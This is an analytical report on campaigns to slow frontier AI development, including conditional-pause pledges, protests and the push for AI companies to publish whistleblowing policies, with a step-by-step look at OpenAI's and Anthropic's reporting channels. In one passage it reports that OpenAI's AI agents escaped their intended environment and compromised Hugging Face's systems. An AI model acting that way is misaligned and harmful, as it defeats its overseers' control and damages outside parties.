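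*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more careful approach, a pledge in which each signer agrees to walk away from their work only if at least a set number of employees at every frontier AI company also sign. This removes the main objection to resigning alone, which is that the company will hire a replacement and carry on. But the pledge would take effect only if staff at the least willing company reached the threshold, and signing publicly would expose people to their managers long before then. The paper suggests first surveying staff to find out whether they would accept any version of the pledge.

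Departing employees mostly cite what they saw at work as their reason for leaving. Jan Leike, who now leads safety research at Anthropic, said on leaving OpenAI that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities, according to The American Bazaar. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month of the hunger strikes, reportedly because the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

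Jacob Coxon came closest to repeating what the protesters say. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that staff at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company. But he cited his experience from three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentioned no outside campaign.

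Coxon also appealed to other researchers, asking whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, though in the quoted words Coxon asks people to speak up, not to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed at the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that Anthropic "is trying its best". Employees can accept nearly everything the protesters say about the risk and still think the best place to reduce it is inside the company.

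The lack of anyone crediting a protest is some evidence about the effect of protests, because people who resign in public usually explain why at length. Suppose 20 employees have done so, and that anyone moved by a protest had a 50% chance of saying so. If protests had moved six of the 20, the chance that none of the six would mention it is less than 2%. If protests had moved only two, the chance is 25%. The lack of any mention is therefore good evidence against a large effect on public resignations and weak evidence against a small one. It is almost no evidence about employees who left quietly, or who stayed and began raising the subject in meetings.

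### What executives said

At Davos in January 2026, four months after the hunger strike, Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, which is close to what Trazzi had requested. Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The organisers of Stop The AI Race cite both remarks and point out that Hassabis's matches their main request to DeepMind.

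Hassabis very probably knew about the strike, since it took place outside his company's office and the press covered it, but that alone doesn't show that it influenced him. He had already spoken publicly about AI risk, and endorsing a conditional pause requires no sacrifice while other companies show no sign of agreeing, so he might well have said the same without the strike. Trazzi's request may have made the idea easier to discuss, but nobody has produced evidence that it changed Hassabis's mind.

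In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. But by July the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Sloan thought this captured the spirit of the marchers' demand. Trazzi pointed out in reply to statements of this kind that expecting to do something is not a commitment to do it. The July march is unlikely to have prompted the text, since Sloan was quoting it the day after, but earlier marches might have.

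OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August, weeks after the July march, but Axios reports that it did so because its AI agents had just escaped their intended environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The pause was also brief or partial enough that OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August, as Nolan notes.

The protesters asked for public promises, so a company that says nothing has not met their request. Its executives may still have paid attention to the protesters or discussed the subject with staff.

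### Threats, arrests and their effect on staff

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and Stop AI has since said it removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025.

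In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups said he had never been a member.

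Goldman reports that researchers disagree about how far such groups are responsible for attacks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame attacks on the existence of groups that campaign for regulation or a pause, and warned that ignoring the groups' concerns could feed resentment.

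Employees who have had to shelter because of a reported threat to murder people have an understandable reason to avoid protesters they don't know.

There is little evidence, though, that staff became more hostile to critics. The people who avoided eye contact in March may have felt fear or resentment, but commuters often avoid eye contact with protesters of any kind. Nolan reports that three months after the attempted firebombing, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter, which called for tools to slow automated AI development. So even if some employees were hostile to protesters, many still voiced a related worry.

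Confrontational groups can also help moderate ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular, she said, but they drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. She added that violence can taint a whole movement.

### The comparison with animal welfare campaigns

Supporters of corporate pressure often cite campaigns for farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy, which funds many of these campaigns, credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years, including promises by large supermarkets and fast-food chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Of the companies whose deadlines had passed, 88% had kept their promise. Some groups negotiated politely, while others threatened protests and bad publicity.

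A company will usually agree to a campaign's demand when resisting would cost more. Suppose a restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs and cage-free ones cost 15% more. Agreeing would cost it $1.5 million a year, and a moderately large campaign could plausibly threaten more than that. OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year in February 2026, according to Platformer. If pausing AI development cost it 5% of that, it would lose $1.25 billion, more than 800 times as much as the restaurant chain, and it might also fall behind its competitors.

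The conditional pause is a clever answer to this problem, because a company that promises to pause gives up little until all the others have promised too. But the promise is easy to make largely because the pause is unlikely to take effect. If each of six companies had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all six agreeing would be about 26%. At 50% each, it would be under 2%. Chinese companies would have to agree as well, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

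Animal campaigners could also approach companies one by one, and each success helped some hens regardless of what other companies did. AI campaigners can collect conditional promises to pause one company at a time, but development doesn't slow until every company has signed. Inspectors can see whether a barn has cages, whereas the Anthropic Institute acknowledges that the systems for verifying a pause don't yet exist.

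AI companies have brands that customers can punish, as the ChatGPT boycott showed. Several protesters on 3 March told Platformer that they already used Claude, Anthropic's model. Switching to Claude may hurt OpenAI over a Pentagon contract, but it doesn't slow the AI race, because Anthropic is competing too. In September 2026, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make them more sensitive to bad publicity.

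AI companies are in one respect easier targets than restaurants, because they depend on a small number of researchers who are hard to replace, some of whom share the protesters' fears. That advantage is most useful when the request demands little of the company, the company can meet it without waiting for its rivals, and outsiders can check the result, as with publishing a document. Stopping frontier development meets none of these conditions.

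## The campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign asking frontier AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which is a much easier request than a pause. Anthropic has since published part of its policy, and OpenAI has replaced the one it had already published. Both had other reasons to act, and four other companies that AIWI targeted appear to have published nothing new.

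### What the campaign asked for

AIWI launched the campaign on 30 July at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington, with the support of more than 30 organisations and experts. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig and the anti-corruption group Transparency International among them. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed. The Right to Warn letter had called for a reporting process that staff could trust. The new campaign started with a smaller request, that companies publish their policies, because outsiders could verify whether they had done so.

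The campaign targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. All six had said publicly that they had some arrangement for whistleblowers, but only OpenAI had published its policy, in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements.

AIWI asked companies to start with policy transparency, which meant publishing the full text of the whistleblowing policy, including who could report, what they could report, who would investigate and how quickly. The more ambitious step was outcome transparency. According to AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, this would include the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, how many whistleblowers later left the company, and whether staff knew about and trusted the system.

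A published policy doesn't show whether the company follows it. In the comments on the launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI gave the example of a company that moves the person who complained to another team and leaves those responsible in place. The policy might forbid this, but only figures on what happened to whistleblowers would show whether it occurs.

AIWI argued that publishing these policies would not reveal trade secrets, because they contain procedures and legal guarantees. It pointed to companies that already publish theirs, such as the chip equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken. It also cited a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

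This argument is convincing as far as it goes, because knowing which committee receives complaints would not help a rival train a model. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that such laws could expose trade secrets. But that objection is about what employees might reveal when they report a concern, and publishing the policy doesn't change what they might reveal.

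AIWI went too far, though, in claiming that there was "no business case for secrecy". Lawyers have to review a policy before a company publishes it, and critics can quote its promises if the company breaks them. AIWI also said it had good reason to believe that several companies' policies violated the EU's whistleblowing directive. If so, those companies would have a strong motive for secrecy, because publishing the policies would give regulators evidence, and their staff would have an equally strong reason to want to read them.

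If a company's published outcome figures show a single retaliation complaint in a year, colleagues may be able to guess who made it. Combining figures from several years would reduce this risk. Companies should already have some of the figures, because California's SB 53 requires them to report whistleblowing activity to their officers and directors every quarter.

### Public pressure, private talks and questions from staff

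AIWI planned to start gently, by showing companies how better reporting channels could benefit them. It would then help employees understand the gaps and demand more, and after that apply public pressure. It also had methods that it wouldn't disclose. Its launch newsletter promised to recognize companies that published their policies and celebrate those that published outcomes. AIWI's later praise for OpenAI and Anthropic was therefore partly a campaign tactic and not a neutral verdict.

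AIWI asked employees to share the call and to ask their managers why the company did not publish its policy. This is much less risky than resigning or talking to a journalist, but an employee who asks about the policy may look like someone who is about to use it. AIWI's own interviews suggest why few people would ask. One insider said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about whistleblowing procedures, and a former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken training on the procedures.

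The same interviews provide perhaps the best argument for publication, which is that staff can read a public policy at home without anyone at work knowing. AIWI also said that every insider it had spoken to supported publication, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are not typical employees. No public account describes an employee asking a company's leaders the campaign's question, or how the leaders answered.

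Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer in December 2025 that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch, and had asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Koch said AIWI was comfortable with its legal position.

Koch would not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it privately. Naming it would have increased public pressure but probably ended the talks. The choice was reasonable, but it left that company's employees unaware of how their employer had reacted to a question about protecting them.

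The letter shows that managers or lawyers at one company took the campaign seriously enough to threaten legal action, although outsiders saw no response until Koch mentioned the letter months later. Other companies that seem to ignore the campaign may therefore be paying attention to it too. The letter doesn't show that the campaign was working at that company, because the company may have become less willing to publish its policy once its lawyers were treating AIWI as an opponent.

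### How the companies responded

Anthropic moved first, in December 2025, by publishing a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct, including breaches of the law, falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance and have it reviewed internally and externally, but it did not promise to publish the results. AIWI noted that Anthropic had once informally shared some information on the use of its reporting channel in a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

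OpenAI followed in January 2026, replacing its three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI and a group of outside experts had assessed the old version and discussed their findings with OpenAI's leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy any frontier AI company had published. But the policy contained nothing about monitoring how well the system worked or reporting on its use, so OpenAI had made no progress towards outcome transparency.

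The longer policy did not end criticism of OpenAI. After the company dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) accused it of policing "its own safety staff, but not … its own behavior".

The other four companies appear to be where they were at the launch:

| Company | Public in July 2025 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
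| OpenAI | Full policy | Longer policy, January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Fragments | Policy on breaches of its safety framework, December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | No separate policy published |
| Meta | Code of conduct and a hotline | Policy named in the code but not published |
| xAI | Survey answers | Policy not published |
| Mistral | Basic statement | Policy not published |

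In December 2025, AIWI listed Mistral as having no published whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it listed the other three companies the same way. None of the four is known to have announced one since.

Google would dispute its place in the table, because it told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policies were public. The institute had put the question to the companies it grades in autumn 2025, and Google cited its code of conduct, adding that several internal policies also covered the subject (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The institute did not accept a code of conduct as a public policy. That seems right, because Google also described detailed deadlines for investigating reports, and nobody outside the company can check those without the internal documents.

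xAI's explanation earlier that year was that its policy "only applies to xAI employees", as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records. Any company could say something similar about its staff policies, including those that publish them. By the autumn xAI was giving no reason at all. Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found neither a link to it nor a public copy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

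AIWI's campaign page is an unreliable guide to which companies have published their policies. In June 2026 its table still marked Anthropic's policy as unpublished, as it had in August 2025. AIWI probably forgot to update the table, since its December article had reduced the number of companies yet to publish from five to four, which suggests that it counted Anthropic's partial policy. In July 2026 Anthropic's website still described an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework.

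Other parts of the page did change during those months. The definition of policy transparency now requires a policy to state clearly that it gives individuals enforceable rights. AIWI found no such binding language in OpenAI's new policy, yet the table still gives OpenAI a "Yes". A campaign that asks companies for accurate disclosure should keep its own scorecard current, especially when the scorecard is meant to reward compliance.

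### Did AIWI improve OpenAI's policy?

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived, and AIWI reported this. If OpenAI is right, the assessment could have shaped the text but did not prompt the revision. The public campaign is also unlikely to have prompted it, because AIWI had presented OpenAI as the one company that already published its policy and was mainly pressing it for outcome figures, which the new policy doesn't provide.

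The score of 8 out of 13 is weaker evidence of AIWI's influence than it looks. AIWI graded the policy against its own recommendations and counted partial improvements, including those on two of the three critical recommendations. The recommendations also drew on published standards that OpenAI's lawyers could read for themselves.

If any competent revision had a 50% chance of meeting each of the 13 recommendations, independently of the others, it would meet eight or more about 29% of the time without AIWI's help. If the chance for each were 25%, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The 50% assumption seems more realistic, because much of what AIWI asked for was standard practice elsewhere.

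OpenAI's new deadlines show how hard it is to separate the causes. In autumn 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that its policy set no deadlines for responding to whistleblowers. The January version promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. AIWI had criticised the lack of such commitments. But the institute's questionnaire had also listed acknowledgement within seven days and updates within 30 as the "standard" answer, and California's law requires monthly updates. Any of the three could have led OpenAI to add the deadlines.

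OpenAI's promise to check on people 30 to 45 days after it closes a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment is more likely to reflect AIWI's influence. The institute's questionnaire did not ask about such checks, and AIWI does not list them among California's requirements. However, an experienced compliance officer might have suggested them instead.

California's law clearly influenced OpenAI's new policy, which links to it. But the policy omits several of the law's requirements, such as quarterly reports to directors and an annual notice to staff, which OpenAI would probably have included if it had written the policy mainly to satisfy the law. OpenAI may follow those rules without mentioning them in the policy. The new policy also has provisions for India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, among other places, so the company's growth abroad may explain some of the rewriting.

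### Why Anthropic published

AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. It's fair to say there was no scandal, but the claim about regulators is doubtful because Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in the same month, shortly before the law took effect. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish a whistleblowing policy, but it gave the company's lawyers a reason to work on one.

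The EU's code of practice for AI companies also encouraged them to publish their policies, but less strongly. It mentions publishing the policy on a website as one way to keep it available to workers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). A company can therefore follow the code without publishing its policy.

Pressure from the Future of Life Institute is probably the strongest alternative explanation to AIWI's campaign. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), whose scoring finished before AIWI launched, advised Anthropic to "publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's". Its next survey, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), asked any company with a private policy to explain why, and Anthropic replied that "we expect to share more publicly in the near future". So by November,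 Anthropic was already planning to publish and had told an organisation that was about to grade it.

The institute also signed AIWI's call, so their efforts may have reinforced each other. But the institute had made the request before the campaign existed and would presumably have kept making it without the campaign.

Even together, these pressures did not get every company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced the same Californian law, graders and campaign as the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all three published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. They published what the law required but kept their whistleblowing policies private. A legal requirement to publish these policies would probably achieve more with these companies than another year of campaigning. AIWI may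 have reached a similar view, since three of the four 2026 items at the top of its *Publications* list that July were about legislation.

### Estimating the campaign's share

Some of the evidence that would separate these causes already exists:

- **OpenAI's drafts.** A change that appears only in drafts written after AIWI's assessment arrived, in similar words, would be close to a smoking gun. AIWI has published its full feedback, so anyone can at least compare it with the final policy.
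- **The date of AIWI's assessment.** If it arrived a few days before OpenAI finished the new policy, it can hardly have mattered. AIWI could publish this date without anyone's permission.
- **The date of Anthropic's decision.** A decision taken before 30 July 2025 would rule out the public campaign as the cause, though not earlier private contact.
- **Instructions to company lawyers.** These would show whether the work began as preparation for SB 53.
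- **Messages from staff.** Questions to leaders that mentioned the campaign would be the best sign that its appeal to employees had worked.

Without this evidence, any estimate rests on judgement. Given the law, the institute's advice and OpenAI's example, Anthropic might have had a 45% to 60% chance of publishing by the end of 2025 with no campaign. Under the attribution formula used earlier, AIWI gets about 5% of the credit if it raised the chance from 60% to 63%, and 25% if it raised it from 45% to 60%.

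| Change | Campaign's estimated share | Main reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic published a partial policy | 5–25% | The institute had already asked, and SB 53 was about to take effect |
| OpenAI decided to revise its policy | 0–10% | OpenAI says the work had already begun |
| OpenAI met eight of the recommendations | 0–40% | Perhaps none, and at most about three, depended on AIWI's advice |

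The upper figure for OpenAI's text is the highest because AIWI gave the company specific written advice and discussed it with people who could change the document. That influence would have come through OpenAI's leaders. The campaign also asked employees to question their managers, which may have had an unreported effect but probably accounts for only a small fraction of these shares.

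## Internal reporting channels at the leading AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have published what they promise an employee who reports a danger. OpenAI's deadlines do not cover most concerns about AI safety, and Anthropic's published policy appears to set no deadlines. The evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral is mostly codes of conduct, brief statements and answers to a questionnaire. No company publishes figures showing whether staff use or trust its channel.

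### OpenAI's policies of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to the announcement of its current policy (OpenAI 2026). AIWI found that the three-page policy OpenAI published that October let anonymous reporters exchange messages with the company, covered breaches of the law and of the employee handbook, and protected contractors as well as employees. But the policy gave the legal team a large role, let OpenAI choose whether to tell reporters anything, and left unclear what would trigger an independent investigation.

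OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) has nine pages of general rules and four pages of country-specific rules. The compliance team now runs the hotline, tracks each concern, consults experts and reports back to the person who raised it. This reduces the legal team's conflict of interest.

It is still unclear who is in charge of whistleblowing at OpenAI. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company said that the board, the compliance and legal department, and human resources each had a role, but it did not name one body with primary responsibility. The institute gave it 3 out of 10 for having a designated, impartial recipient for reports. AIWI also thought it was unclear whether the compliance team was independent of lawyers and executives.

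The new policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct, which means breaking the law or a company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so employees don't have to identify a broken rule. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks.

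OpenAI's policy sets weaker procedures for the broader category of AI safety concerns than for misconduct. For misconduct reports, OpenAI "aims" to acknowledge the report within two business days and commits to an update within 30 days, though "extenuating circumstances" can delay the update. For AI safety concerns, the policy sets no deadline, and the review "is not considered a formal investigation". AIWI praised the deadlines without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct reports.

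AIWI found no information about appealing the outcome of a report, no direct route to the board's safety committee, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

The ban on retaliation may be hard to enforce. OpenAI says in the policy that it will protect people who speak up in good faith, but AIWI found no language that makes this binding beyond what the law already requires. Transformer noted that most OpenAI staff work "at will", which generally means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI added that OpenAI had not ruled out using attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret, to withhold its discussions of a report. If it did, an employee who later claimed retaliation might lack the best evidence.

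Protection also varies by country. In the EU, OpenAI needs a reporter's explicit consent before revealing their identity to anyone beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. Its policy makes no such promise to employees in San Francisco. EU rules also cover former employees, but OpenAI left them out when the institute asked whom its policy protects from retaliation.

An employee can also become the subject of a report. The policy lists leaking to the media and taking company documents off the company's computer systems as examples of misconduct, unless the law protects doing so. Someone who copies test results to prove a concern could therefore need legal advice before reporting it.

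### One report at OpenAI, step by step

Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco believes that colleagues skipped a required test for dangerous capabilities on a model the company plans to release in ten days.

The engineer must first decide whether to use the channel. OpenAI says safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of work, but lets staff go to the compliance team or the hotline at any time. It also says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the content of the report may still identify the engineer. If only six people knew about the planned test and two of them decided to skip it, only four could have sent the report.

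Someone at OpenAI must then decide whether to treat the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern, because a skipped test fits both categories. Intentionally breaching a company policy on testing is misconduct, and failing to follow the Preparedness Framework is one of the listed AI safety concerns. The category may depend on whether somebody broke the rule on purpose, which the engineer probably doesn't know and an investigation would normally establish. The policy does not specify who chooses the category or whether the engineer can object, although the choice affects almost everything that follows.

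| | If OpenAI treats it as misconduct | If OpenAI treats it as an AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Aims for two business days | No time given |
| Who examines it | An investigation team | Compliance staff and subject experts |
| What they ask | Did anyone break the law or a policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Progress update | Within 30 days, with exceptions | No time given |
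| Who else may hear of it | A manager, and possibly the board's audit committee | Possibly senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned |

If a complaint counts as a report of misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator may come from the security department, which also reportedly built the tool for tracing leaks, so an anonymous reporter might hesitate to answer the department's follow-up questions. OpenAI might not investigate a report it considers too vague.

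The investigator then discusses the findings with colleagues, for example in human resources, and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The policy doesn't cover cases where that manager wanted the launch to go ahead. The earlier conflict check may catch the problem, but OpenAI does that check when it assigns the case, before anyone has established who knew about the skipped test.

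Under OpenAI's policy, the company "may" make contact 30 to 45 days after a case closes to check for retaliation, but it does not have to. The check is also meant for certain kinds of cases, and the examples do not include breaches of safety policy. An engineer who reported a skipped test might therefore get no check unless they first complained of retaliation.

If a report counts as an AI safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team reviews it with experts, who will probably be other OpenAI staff. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function could engage outside experts without approval, but it selected only consultation with internal experts from the survey's list of sources of technical expertise.

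The reviewers' main task is to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If a senior manager had the authority to waive the test and consulted the right colleagues, the review could end without anyone judging whether the waiver was safe.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for handling some concerns this way. Researchers disagree constantly about how much testing is enough, and a formal investigation of every disagreement would waste time and make people defensive. The argument is much weaker for the factual question of whether a test took place, because an investigator with access to the records could probably settle it quickly.

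The compliance team may send the concern "as appropriate" to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's safety committee, which leaves that decision to the reviewers. Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the institute has recommended that OpenAI remove, so winning the group's support would not necessarily change the company's decision.

A series of reasonable decisions can keep a report from reaching the board. Suppose an engineer's concern gets there only if compliance staff find it clear enough, the experts think it serious, the team decides to escalate it, and senior leaders do not settle it themselves. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met (an invented figure), independently of the others, the board hears about the concern only 41% of the time.

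The process may also be too slow. The policy doesn't provide for delaying a launch while a report is pending, and the 30-day update could arrive 20 days after the release. The engineer is still free to contact a government agency at any time without telling OpenAI first.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is narrower than OpenAI's policy but gives staff a clearer choice of whom to report to. Anthropic has not published its internal policy on other misconduct. Its *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

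Anthropic staff can report breaches anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. According to AIWI, under the version published in December 2025, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan held that post at the time. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seemed able to use the channel.

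Anthropic has since told the institute that an update in February 2026 added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An employee who is unsure can now raise the question without accusing anyone, which is useful because many possible breaches will depend on how the policy is interpreted.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires that staff have more than one possible recipient for a report, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. An executive who sits on the board would satisfy this rule, so it does not guarantee that an outside director will see the complaint, although it sounds more independent than sending the report to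 the president.

Anthropic's board also receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether or not the company has substantiated them. If the company substantiates a report involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" tell the public. OpenAI's policy contains no comparable commitment to update its board regularly.

The weakest part of the design is that the same officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it. An employee who thinks Anthropic released a model in breach of the policy may therefore be complaining about a decision the officer approved. It is unclear whether such a complaint would count as a report about the officer's conduct, so a cautious employee would send it to another recipient from the start.

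Anthropic's policy also lacks several protections that OpenAI's provides, at least for reports of misconduct. The institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 for giving feedback within three months. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises only to investigate "promptly". Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 0 for a right of appeal.

Which breaches staff can report depends on what Anthropic has committed to do, and the company loosened its commitments in February 2026. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards that would keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The current version presents many of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. It also describes the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap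 as "not hard commitments", so missing one would not by itself be a reportable breach.

Anthropic told the institute that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns that may not involve a breach of any specific policy. If so, its internal policy may cover them, but outsiders can't read it. OpenAI's published definition of a safety concern is clearer on this point, but its procedure for handling such concerns is weaker.

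Anthropic does more to ensure that some employees know enough to object. It shares its complete Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 staff, who can raise concerns if they think the public version omits too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance were supposed to receive the complete reports. Most now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's growth and the sensitivity of the material are plausible reasons for the change, but fewer people can now check exactly what the company has removed.

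### What Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral disclose

**Google DeepMind** publicly relies on Google's code of conduct, which lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. In a Future of Life Institute survey in autumn 2025, Google said its internal policies covered all five types of concern listed, including misleading regulators or outside evaluators about AI capabilities, which OpenAI did not select. Google also said staff could report anonymously and that it had technical measures to protect their identity. When the institute repeated the survey in 2026, Google answered that nothing had changed and skipped the detailed questions.

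**Meta** has a public hotline and code of conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute, in late 2025 it had not publicly explained why its whistleblowing policy was private. In its response to the 2026 survey, Meta said the full policy was available to all its personnel and summarised in the code of conduct.

Meta also said it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people would understand the technical issues, but the Chief AI Officer is also likely to be responsible for the work that staff are complaining about. Meta did not mention another route for complaints about that executive in its answer.

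**xAI** did not complete the 2026 survey, so its answers from autumn 2025 are the latest available. It said then that staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a government authority. The only concerns it selected were violations of laws and regulations, so an employee worried about a legal but dangerous decision might not be covered. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter. It set no deadlines and listed no specific forms of retaliation that its policy prohibited.

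**Mistral** discloses the least. It says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report potential issues or fraud, but it doesn't make clear whether "users" includes employees. Mistral did not complete the 2026 survey either.

### How the companies scored in 2026

The Future of Life Institute uses three indicators for whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. For quality, it scores 29 items from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The July 2026 edition used evidence collected up to 3 June.

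| Company | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Oversight of the system | AI safety | Overall | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
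| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Brief public statement |

The gap between the top four companies and the other two is large, but part of it reflects how much each company disclosed. The institute gives a 0 when it has no information, so a low score does not prove that a company lacks a protection.

The order of the top three means very little, because correcting one or two individual scores could change it. For example, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for letting anonymous reporters communicate with investigators, although the hotline allows this, according to OpenAI's policy. Changing that 0 to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google.

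The scoring may also favour companies that keep their policies private. In the autumn 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, after internal channels failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose "Full".

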